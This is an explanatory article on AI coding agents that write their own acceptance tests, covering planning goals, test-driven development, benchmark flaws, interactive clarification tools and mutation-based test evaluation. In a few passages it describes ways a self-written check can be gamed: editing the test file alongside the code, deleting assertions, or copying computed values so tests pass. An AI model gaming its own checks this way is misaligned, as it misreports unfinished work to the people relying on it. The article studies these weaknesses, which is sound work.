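# AI agents that write executable acceptance tests for their own work

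## What is an executable acceptance test, and what does it replace?

An executable acceptance test is a small program that checks whether a piece of work does what the person who requested it wanted. It runs the work, compares the result with the expected one, and reports a pass or a failure. Programmers have written such tests for decades. AI coding agents, which are language models with access to files and a command line, now write them too, often for their own work. The agent receives a request in ordinary language, turns some of it into tests, and changes the code until those tests pass.

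An acceptance test is a check that represents what the requester wants, so that passing it counts as finishing the task. A check is any executable condition on a result, such as an assertion in a test file or a query on a table. Agents write these tests because no program can evaluate whether an ordinary sentence is true of a body of code. Earlier planning agents didn't need to write them, because their designers supplied the goal in a form that a program could test.

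### The goal condition of a planning agent

Automated planning is the branch of AI that finds actions that lead from a starting state to a goal. A planning agent has a goal condition φ, a statement about the state of the world that a program can evaluate as true or false. *Deterministic Representation and Acting* (Nau, 2025) gives an example with one robot, two containers and three docks. The robot starts at dock d2, carrying container c1. The goal condition is loc(c1) = d1, meaning that c1 is at dock d1. The robot can satisfy it with two actions, driving to d1 and putting the container down. The condition does not specify where the robot or the second container must end up, so many final states satisfy it.

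In Nau's procedure Run-Lookahead, the agent observes the state and tests φ. If φ is true, it stops. If φ is false, it looks for a plan and reports failure if it can't find one. Otherwise it carries out only the plan's first action, then observes the state and tests φ again. If the container falls off on the way, the next observation shows that it isn't at d1, so φ stays false and the agent keeps working. A simpler procedure in the same lectures, Run-Plan, carries out a list of actions and returns success at the end of the list. It detects a missed goal only if the designer adds a line that tests for one.

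Designers of programming languages for agents encountered the same difference. Many of their languages represented a goal as a procedure to execute. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* calls this a goal-to-do and contrasts it with a goal-to-be, or declarative goal, which describes the state the agent should bring about. *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems* combines the two in a construct, Goal(s, P, f), which means "achieve s using the plans P, and fail if f becomes true". Execution stops only when s or f becomes true. In the paper's example, a hungry cat has a plan for reaching food on a table. If it finds food on a shelf along the way, it eats there and abandons the rest of the plan, whereas an agent that stored only the plan would continue to the table. If someone has removed the food from the table, the cat completes every jump without reaching its goal,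 but an agent that stored only the plan would count this as success.

### An agent that receives a sentence

A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, runs its commands and controls when it stops. When the model calls a tool to read a file, make an edit or run a command, the harness carries out the call and returns the result, including any error messages. The model then uses that result to generate its next step. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI's account of its coding agent, this cycle repeats until the model stops calling tools and writes a message to the user, for instance to report that it has added a file.

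That message ends the run whether or not the code does what the user asked. As in Run-Plan without the extra line, only the model that did the work decides whether it is complete.

Suppose a shop manager asks such an agent to make the monthly export leave out cancelled orders. Before touching the export, the agent could write this:

```python
def test_export_leaves_out_cancelled_orders():
    shop = Shop()
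    shop.add_order(id=1, status="paid")
    shop.add_order(id=2, status="cancelled")
    assert exported_ids(shop) == [1]
```

On the unchanged program, the export lists both orders and the test fails. The agent edits the code, runs the test, and reads the result, repeating these steps until the test passes. The test now does the job that φ did in Run-Lookahead, but it is a stopping condition only if the harness runs it and prevents the run from ending while it fails. If only the model runs the test, a failure is just more output for the model to read, and it can still write its closing message.

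Accuracy, independence and stability made φ useful to the planning agent. A self-written test, meaning one written by the same agent or model that does the work, is not guaranteed to have any of these properties.

φ is accurate if it is true exactly when the goal holds. In the planning formalism it is accurate by definition, because the goal states are the states that satisfy the formula. But a test derived from a sentence can be wrong in two ways. It can pass unfinished work, as the test above would if the export dropped every even-numbered order. It can also reject finished work, for example by calling a function by a name that another correct solution would not use. The manager also didn't specify whether a refunded order counts as cancelled, so whoever writes a test that covers refunds has to decide.

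Independence means that the truth of φ does not depend on what the agent believes about its own work. Run-Lookahead achieves this by observing the world again after every action. Older agents had this independence to varying degrees. Winikoff and colleagues define s and f as formulas over the agent's beliefs. In GOAL, the language that de Boer and colleagues introduce, an agent drops a goal once it believes the goal is achieved, and executing an action updates its beliefs directly, so an agent with a wrong model of its actions could drop a goal it had not reached. Running a test helps because the code produces the same result whatever the agent expected. But the agent also chose the test's expected value, and if it misread the request when writing the code, it may well have misread it in the same way when writing the test.

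A goal φ is stable if it stays the same while the agent acts. In Nau's example, the actions are moving, loading and unloading a robot, and none of them changes the goal. A test, however, is a file, usually stored beside the code, so the tool that edits the code can also edit the test.

### Test-driven development

The agents' way of working comes from human programmers. In test-driven development (TDD), a programmer writes each test before the code that the test will judge. The programmer Kent Beck, in *Canon TDD*, who rediscovered the method in the 1990s and wrote the standard book on it, gives the steps as follows:

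1. List the cases in which the new behaviour should work, along with any existing behaviour that the change might break.
2. Turn exactly one item on the list into a runnable test.
3. Change the program until that test and all earlier ones pass, adding new cases to the list as they come to mind.
4. If the design needs it, tidy the code without changing what it does, which programmers call refactoring.
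5. Go back to step 2 until the list is empty.

O'Reilly's *The Money Example*, the opening part of Beck's book, includes running the new test and seeing it fail before changing anything, a step the list leaves implicit. A test that passes before anyone has done the work cannot show whether the work is finished.

Beck also lists mistakes, several of which apply to agents with little change. One is deleting assertions so that a test only appears to pass. Another is copying the program's computed value into the test as the expected value, which removes the double check that gives the test much of its worth. A third is converting the whole list into tests at the start. Passing the first test may change a decision that all the others depend on, and the programmer then has to rewrite them. An agent that writes all its acceptance tests before coding departs from Beck's method here. TDD lets the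 tests grow and change during the work because a programmer who knows their purpose supervises the changes, so it is a weaker model for a fixed goal condition than it looks.

Test-driven development has a stopping rule. A programmer quoted in TDD MOOC's *What is TDD* says, "I'm not done until all the tests that I can imagine are all passing." Under this rule, a programmer can stop while the code still fails in cases they didn't imagine.

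The evidence that TDD helps human teams is favourable, with large caveats. Aranda (2012), in *Realizing quality improvement through test driven development*, reviews what he considers one of the stronger studies. In it, Nachiappan Nagappan and three colleagues compared four teams that had adopted TDD, three at Microsoft and one at IBM, with similar projects that had not. Before release, the TDD teams' products had 40% to 90% fewer defects for their size. InfoQ's *TDD Improves Quality* (2009) reports that managers estimated initial development took 15% to 35% longer, although the teams thought lower maintenance costs made up for this. The researchers made the comparison after the fact, and the Microsoft teams had chosen TDD, so part of the difference may come from the kind of team that chooses it. Aranda adds that the wider literature is mixed.

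*TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025), a paper on test-driven coding agents, cites a smaller experiment that avoids some of this problem. It split 24 professional engineers into two groups, and the group using TDD scored 18% higher on functional tests but took 16% more time. It is also hard to know who practises TDD. TDD MOOC cites a 2017 study in which only 12% of the developers who claimed to use the method followed it.

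### Acceptance tests and the oracle

Many of the tests a programmer writes under TDD check one function or small part of a program. A customer acceptance test checks the system as a user experiences it, and defines what the software must do before the customer will accept it. In acceptance-test-driven development, customers, programmers and testers agree on these tests before anyone writes the code. Teams often write them as three-part scenarios, such as "*Given* one paid order and one cancelled order, *when* the manager runs the monthly export, *then* the file lists only the paid order." Tools can attach code to each part, so the customer can read the scenario and a computer can run it. The three parts correspond closely to the initial state, the action and the condition on the result in a planning problem.

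An agent that writes its own acceptance test follows the form of this practice, but nobody who knows what the request meant has reviewed the test and agreed to it.

Every test needs a source for its expected result, which testers call the oracle. In acceptance-test-driven development, the oracle is the customer. In other settings it may be a hand calculation, an older version of the program, or a reference solution already accepted as correct. Beck's warning about copied values concerns the oracle. When a test takes its expected result from the program it is checking, a wrong answer passes as easily as a right one. When a model writes tests for its own work, the oracle is usually the model's own interpretation of the request.

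### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

Researchers who study coding agents also need an oracle, and much of their evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request on the code-sharing site GitHub) that a developer has already resolved. According to Brand and Denain's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025), the agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the repair. It returns a patch, which is a set of changes to that code. The developer's original patch serves as the reference solution. The benchmark grades the agent's patch with held-out tests, which the agent never sees.

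These tests fall into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the unchanged program and pass once someone has done the task correctly. Regression tests pass before the change and must still pass after it, so they catch repairs that break something else. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the algebra library SymPy, where the function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The fail-to-pass test calls the function on that input and asserts that the result equals the expression. A patch resolves the issue only if every test in both groups passes.

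A fail-to-pass test must first fail, as in TDD, and then pass on a solution known to be correct. Han and colleagues apply the same standard to tests that agents write. An agent in the middle of a task can confirm only that the test fails, because it has no correct solution to run the test on.

The held-out tests are independent of the agent's beliefs and stable, because the agent cannot edit them. Their accuracy is much less certain, even though human developers wrote them. In the original SWE-bench, the code could pass one test only by issuing a warning whose exact wording the issue never mentioned. OpenAI therefore had 93 developers screen 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each, and discarded any task in which at least one reviewer found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and the 500 in SWE-bench Verified come from the remainder.

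Even after this, some tasks were faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers re-examined 138 tasks that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue didn't mention, so correct patches that used any other name failed. That is about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, not counting any outside the audit. Brand and Denain had earlier put the error rate at 5% to 10%. OpenAI also found that every model it examined could reproduce the original repair or details of the task text for some tasks, a sign that those tasks were in the models' training data.

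OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too. Absolute scores on either benchmark therefore need caution. Comparing two ways of working is somewhat safer when the model and tasks are the same, because both are scored with the same faulty tests.

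## How does an agent turn an instruction into a check it can run?

The developers who wrote the tests used in SWE-bench Verified had already fixed the code, so they knew what a correct result looked like. An agent that writes its test first has only the instruction and the current project to work from. It has to decide several details that the instruction doesn't specify, and even a five-word instruction can be interpreted in ways that lead to contradictory tests.

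### From a sentence to a failing test

Suppose a user wants an agent to clean a customer table and gives it the instruction "Keep one row per customer." The agent might go through these steps:

1. It reads the instruction and the project, looking for the code that handles the table, the existing tests, and anything that shows how the project identifies a customer. In this table the only candidate is an email column.
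2. It lists the behaviours that the instruction requires. A customer with several rows should end up with one, and no customer should disappear.
3. It chooses inputs and works out the expected result for each.
4. It finds the interface, meaning the function, command or web page through which a test can reach the behaviour. Here that is an existing function, `clean_customers`, which so far returns its rows unchanged.
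5. It writes the test in the project's own testing framework, using the project's helpers and fixtures (prepared test data) where they exist.
6. It runs the test on the unchanged program and confirms that it fails for the right reason. A test with a misspelled import also fails, but that failure has nothing to do with duplicate customers.

The trouble starts at step 3. As input, the agent picks six rows with the emails ann@x.org, Ann@x.org, bob@x.org, bob@x.org, cy@x.org and di@x.org. If two rows belong to the same customer only when their addresses match exactly, the function should merge Bob's rows and return five. If capital letters don't matter, Ann's rows merge too and four remain. Either reading gives a sensible test:

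```python
EMAILS = ["ann@x.org", "Ann@x.org", "bob@x.org",
          "bob@x.org", "cy@x.org", "di@x.org"]
ROWS = [{"email": email} for email in EMAILS]

def test_exact_match():
    assert len(clean_customers(ROWS)) == 5

def test_ignoring_case():
    assert len(clean_customers(ROWS)) == 4
```

No program can pass both tests. Both fail on the unchanged program, which returns six rows, so step 6 doesn't help the agent choose between them. Most mail providers treat the two spellings of Ann's address as one mailbox, but the email standard allows a server to treat them as different, so four rows is the more likely answer but not a certain one. The project may contain better evidence. If its login code converts addresses to lower case before comparing them, four is probably right, but an agent that skipped that file in step 1 would have to guess.

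Both tests also only count rows, so a program that returned the first five rows would pass `test_exact_match` with Bob still in twice and Di missing. Comparing the addresses would catch that. A real table would also have other columns, and if Bob's two rows had different phone numbers, the instruction wouldn't determine which one to keep.

Boundary value analysis, a standard testing technique, chooses inputs at and just beside each limit in a requirement. He, Chen and Cao (2026) used it in *From What to How* to build a benchmark of 30 small Java projects, with five or six test cases for each requirement. They stated whether each limit was itself included, since readers can take "within" and "between" either way. The language models they evaluated wrote acceptance tests that ran about as much of the code as the human-written tests did. But the models could see the finished code, and a test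 can run a line of code without checking its result.

### The forms a check can take

The two customer tests are example assertions, each with one input and one expected result. A user can read them at a glance, which matters if the user has to approve them. They don't check any other input, so a program that handled only these six addresses would pass.

A bug-reproducing test is an example assertion whose input comes from a reported failure, like the SymPy test that calls `kernS` on the expression that used to crash it. The report usually supplies the input and often the wrong output, so the agent has less to guess. But the test covers only the reported failure, so a repair that treats that one expression as a special case will pass even if the function still crashes on other expressions.

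The Given/When/Then scenarios of acceptance-test-driven development keep the example in ordinary language. A scenario for the table might read "*Given* two rows for Ann, one spelled with a capital letter, *when* the cleaning runs, *then* one row for Ann remains." The format requires a starting state and an observable outcome, but the author, or a model, can still name the wrong ones. In *Exploratory Study on Private GPTs for LLM-Driven Test Generation*, Jagielski, Rojas and Abel (2025) asked a small model to write tests for a program that prints "hello world", using a plain-language prompt about a hundred times and a scenario about a hundred times. With the plain-language prompt, 15% of the test files had at least one passing test. With the scenario, the figure was 97% after the researchers repaired missing imports.

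The scenario format may explain only part of the improvement. The scenario also corrected a mistake about the interface in the plain prompt, which described a function that should "return" the greeting, when the program was supposed to print it. On a second task, testing a digit-recognition model, both styles passed less than 10% of the time. When Jagielski and colleagues had the language model write the scenarios itself, it added an unrequested condition that the test data for a digit recogniser should include "other random string data".

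A property is a rule that must hold for every valid input. A testing library generates hundreds or thousands of inputs and looks for one that breaks the rule. With the Python library Hypothesis, the exact-match reading of the instruction becomes:

```python
@given(tables_with_repeated_emails())
def test_one_row_per_email(rows):
    before = {row["email"] for row in rows}
    after = [row["email"] for row in clean_customers(rows)]
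    assert len(after) == len(set(after))   # nobody appears twice
    assert set(after) == before            # nobody disappears
```

This check rejects the program that returns the first five rows, without anyone having to work out a row count. Properties are therefore useful when no one knows the right answer in advance. The test's author has to write the generator carefully, because purely random addresses almost never coincide and the test data would rarely contain a duplicate.

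Amazon's coding environment Kiro derives properties from written requirements. Kiro's *Correctness with Property-based tests* describes how the tool takes an input that breaks a property and shrinks it to the smallest input that still breaks it, so a list of a thousand cars might become a list of two. According to the same page, a property that is too weak or states the wrong rule will pass even when the program behaves incorrectly. If the user wanted Ann's rows merged, the property above states the wrong rule, and it would reject the correct program and pass the wrong one on thousands of inputs instead of one.

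Formal postconditions go furthest. A postcondition is a logical statement about a program's result, and proof software can sometimes establish that it holds for every possible input, which no amount of sampling can do. Write R for the input rows, S for the output rows, and k(r) for whatever identifies the customer in row r. Then "one row per customer" becomes:

- for any two different rows s and t in S, k(s) ≠ k(t);
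- for every r in R there is an s in S with k(s) = k(r);
- every row in S is also in R.

The correct result now depends on k. If k(r) is the address as typed, the six rows must become five, and if it is the address in lower case, they must become four. A prover could show that a program satisfies the first version for every possible table, and Ann would still get two copies of the newsletter. The proof would be valid but for the wrong requirement, because the prover takes k as given. The notation also can't express some requirements, such as that a page should be easy to read. And a proof about code that depends on an outside service holds only if the service behaves as the proof assumes.

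An agent that moves from examples to properties to proofs covers more inputs, but it is no more likely to have read the instruction correctly. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* states that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

### Asking the user about a test

If only the user can say whether the code's behavior is correct, the agent can ask. Few users will volunteer a full set of examples in advance, but most can judge an example they are shown. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced TiCoder, a tool based on this idea. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues developed it further and tested it with programmers in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024).

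TiCoder has a language model write many candidate programs and many candidate tests from the same request, then runs every test on every program. It picks the test that best divides the programs and asks the user whether that test matches what they want. The score of a test t is

min(p, f) / max(p, f),

where p is the number of candidate programs that pass t and f the number that fail it. A test that splits the candidates evenly scores 1, and one that they all pass scores 0. After the user answers, TiCoder discards the programs that disagree with the answer and can ask about another test.

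Suppose the model writes ten versions of `clean_customers`, six with exact matching and four that ignore case. A test with only Bob's two rows scores 0, since every version returns one row. The test that expects five rows from the full table passes on six versions and fails on four, so it scores 4/6, about 0.67, and the user sees it first. The user's answer then removes every version built on the wrong reading. In the paper's example, the user requests a function that accepts "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore", and TiCoder has the user decide whether `aa_bb_cc` should count. The answer should be no, because the user meant exactly two sequences.

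In the user study, 15 programmers each did three short Python tasks. Each task had five candidate programs, four faulty and one correct, and the participant had to identify the correct one or report that none was. Participants used a different assistant for each task: one only listed the programs, one first asked whether two tests should pass or fail, and one asked the participant to fill in the expected outputs of those tests.

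| | Programs only | Pass or fail | Fill in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correctness | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Reported mental effort (0–100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Mean time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |

Only the pass-or-fail version produced a statistically significant gain in correctness. Both versions significantly reduced the effort people reported, but the differences in time could be due to chance. The conditions favored TiCoder because the researchers had chosen tests that each eliminated one or two of the five programs.

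Participants also sometimes got the expected output wrong. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, everyone who saw a test expecting 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3. A wrong answer like this makes TiCoder discard every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues suspect that some participants would also have accepted 3 if the tool had proposed it, and they recommend letting users skip a question.

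Another experiment ran TiCoder on two sets of short programming problems with a simulated user, who answered every question correctly by consulting the reference solution. On one set, GPT-4-32k's first-choice program was correct 67% of the time without questions, 82% after one pass-or-fail question and 84% after five. When the simulated user also supplied outputs, the average gain after five questions was about 46 percentage points according to the abstract, but the 14 model-and-dataset results in the paper average 33.5. Real users make mistakes, so all of these figures are upper bounds. The models are also several generations old.

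Kiro's optional requirements analysis checks for ambiguity in a similar way, before any code exists. A language model translates each requirement into formal logic several times, and a solver groups the logically equivalent translations. If nearly all agree, the tool accepts the majority reading. If a few readings dominate, it finds a situation where the two most common ones differ and asks the user to choose between them. For a requirement to "remove the record", it asks whether the record should be deleted or kept in the database but hidden from users. If the translations vary widely, the tool accepts none of them, and the requirement needs rewording.

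Both tools treat a request as ambiguous when a model's own outputs disagree, so they miss any ambiguity that the model resolves the same way every time. If all ten versions of `clean_customers` used exact matching, the five-row test would score 0 and the user would probably never hear about Ann. Kiro also lets a language model answer the questions in place of the user, which saves time, but only the user knows what the request meant.

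### Approving a specification before the code

A growing family of tools has the user approve a document instead. In spec-driven development, the developer and the agent write a specification, a plan and a list of tasks before the agent writes any code. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) describes four phases in its toolkit, Spec Kit:

- *Specify*: the developer describes what to build and why, and the agent expands this into a detailed specification.
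- *Plan*: the developer names the technologies and constraints, and the agent writes a technical plan.
- *Tasks*: the agent splits the plan into pieces small enough to implement and test separately.
- *Implement*: the agent works through the tasks while the developer reviews each change.

The developer is supposed to check each phase's output before the next begins. Kiro's *Requirements-First Workflow* is similar. It has files for requirements, design and tasks, and the user confirms the requirements before the agent drafts the design. Kiro writes requirements in a fixed pattern, "WHEN...THE SYSTEM SHALL...". One example requires an error message when somebody registers with an email address already in use. A requirement like this is close to a test because it names an action and a visible result.

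A requirement in this form is still prose, which no program can evaluate as true or false. GitHub calls its specifications "executable" in the sense that an agent can turn them into working software. Someone, usually the agent, must translate the prose into checks, and a user who approves the prose has not necessarily approved the translation. For example, "WHEN the cleaning runs THE SYSTEM SHALL keep one row per customer" fits Kiro's pattern but doesn't settle Ann's case. Teams can partly address this by approving the tests too. The consultancy Xebia shows a sample rules file for Spec Kit that requires tests "written and approved before any implementation code". Kiro's property tests, by contrast, are optional by default.

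People may approve these documents without reading them carefully. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom make spec-driven development tools, and examined 266 active public repositories. Most of the tool users read specifications only in part or handed the review to other agents. Nearly all the participants relied on tests written by agents to verify the code, and only some also reviewed the code by hand. In the repositories, 98.3% of the specification files with a recorded history had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the inline comments on them. Some review surely goes unrecorded in repositories, but these figures don't suggest that a second person commonly examines the wording.

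The makers also advise specifying what the software should do, but not how it should do it. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 77.6% of specifications contain implementation detail anyway, and users told them that this detail helps the agent with hard tasks. But such detail can also lead to acceptance tests like the one in SWE-bench Verified that rejected correct patches because they didn't use the name `get_annotation`.

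Evidence that better specifications lead to better software is weak. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) ranked repositories by the quality of their specifications. Bug fixes made up 11.8% of commits in the best third and 20.4% in the worst. But the median number of contributors was four times as high in the best third, so the difference may come from those projects being larger and better run. Approval gates are also only as reliable as whatever enforces them. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) studies a workflow in which the user must approve each stage, but almost every other control relies on the same model following instructions to check itself.

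### Generated acceptance tests for a web shop

Ferreira, Viegas and colleagues (2025), in *Acceptance Test Generation with Large Language Models*, describe two tools that together turn a request into a running test. They built the tools for Critical TechWorks, a software company in the car industry, where users have tried them. Both tools use GPT-4 Turbo. AutoUAT turns a user story, a short description of a feature from the user's point of view, into Given/When/Then scenarios. Test Flow turns those scenarios into scripts that operate a web page through the testing tool Cypress.

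Staff used AutoUAT 166 times in two months and answered the feedback question after 65 of those uses. They called the result useful in 62 of the 65 answers, which is the 95% the study reports, but people who skipped the question may have been less satisfied. One user reported that a scenario revealed an error case the team hadn't considered, and that the team then designed an error screen for it.

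For Test Flow, the researchers inspected 50 generated tests for an online shop, one per scenario. All 50 were valid code, and 30 were usable without changes. Four needed a repair of less than one line, 12 became usable only after the researchers supplied missing context and generated them again, and four were not worth repairing. The reported 92% of "helpful" tests includes the repaired and regenerated ones, while 60% worked without human help. The researchers chose user stories of medium to high quality and found that test quality depended mainly on how clear and complete the stories and scenarios were.

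Test Flow's scripts can be written only after the page is finished, because Test Flow needs the page's HTML to find the buttons and fields they operate. The scenarios can be written earlier, before the code. One script failed because of a real discrepancy between the story and the shop, which hid a button that should have been disabled.

### Req2Test-Bench

An agent that writes its tests first has no finished page or function to look at. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well current agents write tests in that position. Its benchmark, Req2Test-Bench, contains 5,086 Given/When/Then scenarios from eight open-source projects in five programming languages, each paired with the test code the project's developers wrote for it. The agent receives the scenario, the declarations of the functions it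 should exercise, and a copy of the project with the test code for every scenario removed. It must then write the test code for every step of the scenario.

The copy comes in two versions. In the target-hidden version, placeholders replace the code that produces the required behaviour, and the agent can read the rest. In the all-hidden version, placeholders replace the bodies of all the production code, leaving only declarations. Both versions keep shared fixtures and test data. The agent can run commands, but any attempt to trigger the hidden behaviour causes an error. The evaluator runs the finished test once on the complete, correct program.

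Passing there is weak evidence that a test is good, because a scenario whose steps contain no code also passes. The main measure uses mutants, which are copies of the program with one small deliberate fault each. A test kills a mutant if it fails when run on that mutant. A generated test is kill-complete if it passes on the correct program and kills every mutant that the developers' own test kills. This is a stricter standard than a good mutation score, which is the share of mutants that a set of tests kills. The evaluation covered eight combinations of agent, model and reasoning setting on 2,051 scenarios, chosen to avoid near-duplicates. The figures are percentages averaged over the eight projects.

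| Agent and model | Pass, target hidden | Kill-complete, target hidden | Pass, all hidden | Kill-complete, all hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.8 | 33.8 | 75.4 | 33.7 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80.9 | 35.9 | 78.4 | 34.8 |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 80.5 | 34.4 | 73.7 | 30.7 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-6 Sol | 73.5 | 31.3 | 65.3 | 29.1 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-6 Luna | 66.2 | 28.3 | 57.1 | 27.8 |
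| Codex CLI, DeepSeek, reasoning off | 57.6 | 23.6 | 47.4 | 21.3 |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek, reasoning off | 32.7 | 18.1 | 26.5 | 16.6 |
| Aider, DeepSeek, reasoning off | 9.7 | 4.5 | 9.7 | 4.4 |

In about four out of five attempts, the best agents write a test that accepts the correct program, and in about one out of three they write one that matches the developers' test. The lowest scores come largely from runs that delivered no test. Paying more helped little, as GPT-6 Sol cost about 30 times as much per test as GPT-6 Luna but scored three points higher on kill-completeness.

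Three secondary measures compare the generated test with the developers' test by the functions it calls, the lines it runs and the share of the same mutants it kills. Codex CLI with DeepSeek scored 64.2%, 75.9% and 76.3% on them when the target was hidden, counting a failed test as zero. Its passing tests killed 91% of the required mutants on average, so many of them miss only a few faults. Even if killing 95% of the required mutants were enough, only 53.9% of the scenarios would get an adequate test. Among the passing tests that fell short, 77.9% ran a faulty line and still passed, so the test usually reached the fault but didn't check the result closely enough.

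A single developer-written test is an imperfect standard. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's test may miss some of the mutants the developer's test kills and still be a fair check of a narrower reading of the scenario. The agents' job was harder than usual because they had no other tests to imitate, as they would in a real project. But it was also easier in some ways, since they were given the interface and a scenario more structured than most requests.

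The causes of failure correspond closely to the steps of the translation. Of the failing runs of Codex CLI with DeepSeek, 45% used classes or functions that don't exist or connected classes or functions wrongly, and another 25% called real functions in ways that the code rejects. Of the passing tests that fell short, 90% to 99%, depending on the configuration, did so where the scenario left something unstated. The missing detail was often the starting state. In one case from a document library, the developers' test loaded a style from a prepared file, while the agent's test built the style in its own code and killed 10 of 110 mutants. In other cases, the missing detail was the expected outcome. For example, a scenario for a blockchain toolkit named a few fields of a response, but the developers' test compared the whole response.

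In 120 of 200 such tests the researchers examined, the missing information was in the agent's own copy of the project, in fixture files or helper code. Instructing the agent to set up each starting state with the project's own fixtures and helpers raised kill-completeness by 6 to 15 points on two of the projects. When one of the researchers reworded 17 scenarios to include the unstated outcomes, the number of kill-complete tests from GPT-6 Luna rose from 2 to 14, though the researcher could consult the developers' tests and an ordinary requester could not. In another trial, Luna retried 100 requirements for which it had failed to produce a passing test. It succeeded on 39 with plain retries and on 74 when the retries included its own passing tests for smaller, related requirements.

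In one trial, generating three tests and keeping the best raised the rate of kill-complete results by 9 to 10 percentage points over generating one. The evaluator picked the best test by running all three on the correct program and its mutants, neither of which an agent has before it writes the code.

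## How can a check be judged before it is trusted?

An agent in the middle of a task has no correct program to compare against. It has only the unchanged program, the test and, later, its own attempts at a solution. It can use these to identify many useless tests, but not to confirm that a test checks for the right result.

### What an agent can measure during its work

The easiest way to judge a test is to run it before doing the work and see whether it fails, as test-first programmers do. *SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) gave agents 276 GitHub issues, asked for tests that reproduce each reported bug, and ran the tests before and after the developers' repair. The best agent, a version of SWE-agent running on GPT-4, wrote at least one test that failed on the unchanged code for 46.4% of the issues, but it wrote a test that failed before the repair and passed afterward for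 only 19.2%. Some of the other tests had syntax errors or used variables that didn't exist, so they would have failed on any program. Current agents make fewer such mistakes than GPT-4 did, but a first failure still doesn't prove that a test detects the reported bug.

An agent can rule out some of these tests by reading the error message, though the message can't reveal a wrong expected value. LIBRO, an older tool in the same comparison, automates this step by generating several tests, running them all, and keeping the one whose error most resembles the bug report. A single attempt reproduced 9.4% of the bugs, and LIBRO reproduced 14.1%. Using the correct repair to pick the best of five tests reproduced 20.3%, so choosing by error message achieved a little under half of the possible gain.

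Failing first is no help with regression tests, which have to pass before the work starts. For these, the agent can break the code on purpose. Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, replaced the body of every function with a stub that does nothing and looked for vacuous tests, meaning tests that still passed. The vacuous-test rate is

|A \ S| / |A|,

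where A is the set of tests that pass on the real code and S contains those members of A that fail, hang or crash on the stubs. If 50 tests pass on the real code and 45 of them fail on the stubs, the rate is 5/50, or 10%. Among the three agents in the study, Claude Code had the highest average rate, and rates rose from Python through C++ to Rust. A stub is a crude fault, though. In Python the stubs return `None`, so a test that asserts only `result is not None` fails on them and escapes the count.

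The agent can also run a test several times without changing anything. Programmers call a test flaky if its result varies between such runs. Mündler and colleagues dropped 311 of 2,294 tasks because the developers' own tests didn't run or pass reliably on the repaired code. In some Django tasks, for example, web requests occasionally returned a server error although nobody had changed the related code. A flaky test is a poor stopping condition because an agent that keeps rerunning it will eventually see it pass.

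### What takes a reference solution

A reference solution allows two further measurements. A test is valid if it passes on the reference solution, and it is strong if it fails on programs that are wrong. Researchers usually measure strength with the mutation score, which Pasternak and colleagues calculate as

K / V,

where V is the number of mutants that compile and K is the number that the tests kill.

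Suppose the user has decided that capital letters don't matter in the customer table, and that this is the reference solution:

```python
def clean_customers(rows):
    seen, kept = set(), []
    for row in rows:
        key = row["email"].lower()
        if key not in seen:
            seen.add(key)
            kept.append(row)
    return kept
```

Two tests run it on the same six rows as before:

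```python
def test_not_none():
    result = clean_customers(ROWS)
    assert result is not None

def test_exact():
    result = clean_customers(ROWS)
    assert [row["email"] for row in result] == [
        "ann@x.org", "bob@x.org", "cy@x.org", "di@x.org"]
```

A researcher makes 20 mutants of the function. One returns `None`, and one crashes because it reads a misspelled column name. Fifteen return a wrong list of addresses, for instance because the mutation removed `.lower()`. The last three return the right addresses for these six rows but are wrong in other ways. One drops every column except the email, one stops after 100 rows, and one compares only the first letter of each address, which is enough to tell Ann, Bob, Cy and Di apart.

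The first test kills only the `None` mutant and the crashing one, so its mutation score is 2/20, or 10%. The exact test also kills the fifteen mutants that return wrong lists, so its score is 17/20, or 85%.

Line coverage, the share of executable lines that the tests run, is 100% for both. A coverage tool records only which lines ran, so coverage would stay at 100% even if the assertion were deleted. Low coverage is still informative, because a test can't detect a fault in a line it never runs.

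A mutation score can also mislead by itself. A test that fails on every program would appear to detect every mutant, so researchers count only kills by valid tests. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, and no valid test can kill those. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) dealt with both problems. Agents wrote complete test suites for 165 applications from a written specification alone. Each application had 74 mutants on average. Every mutant violated a single requirement and failed at least one test in a reference suite, so a score of 100% was possible.

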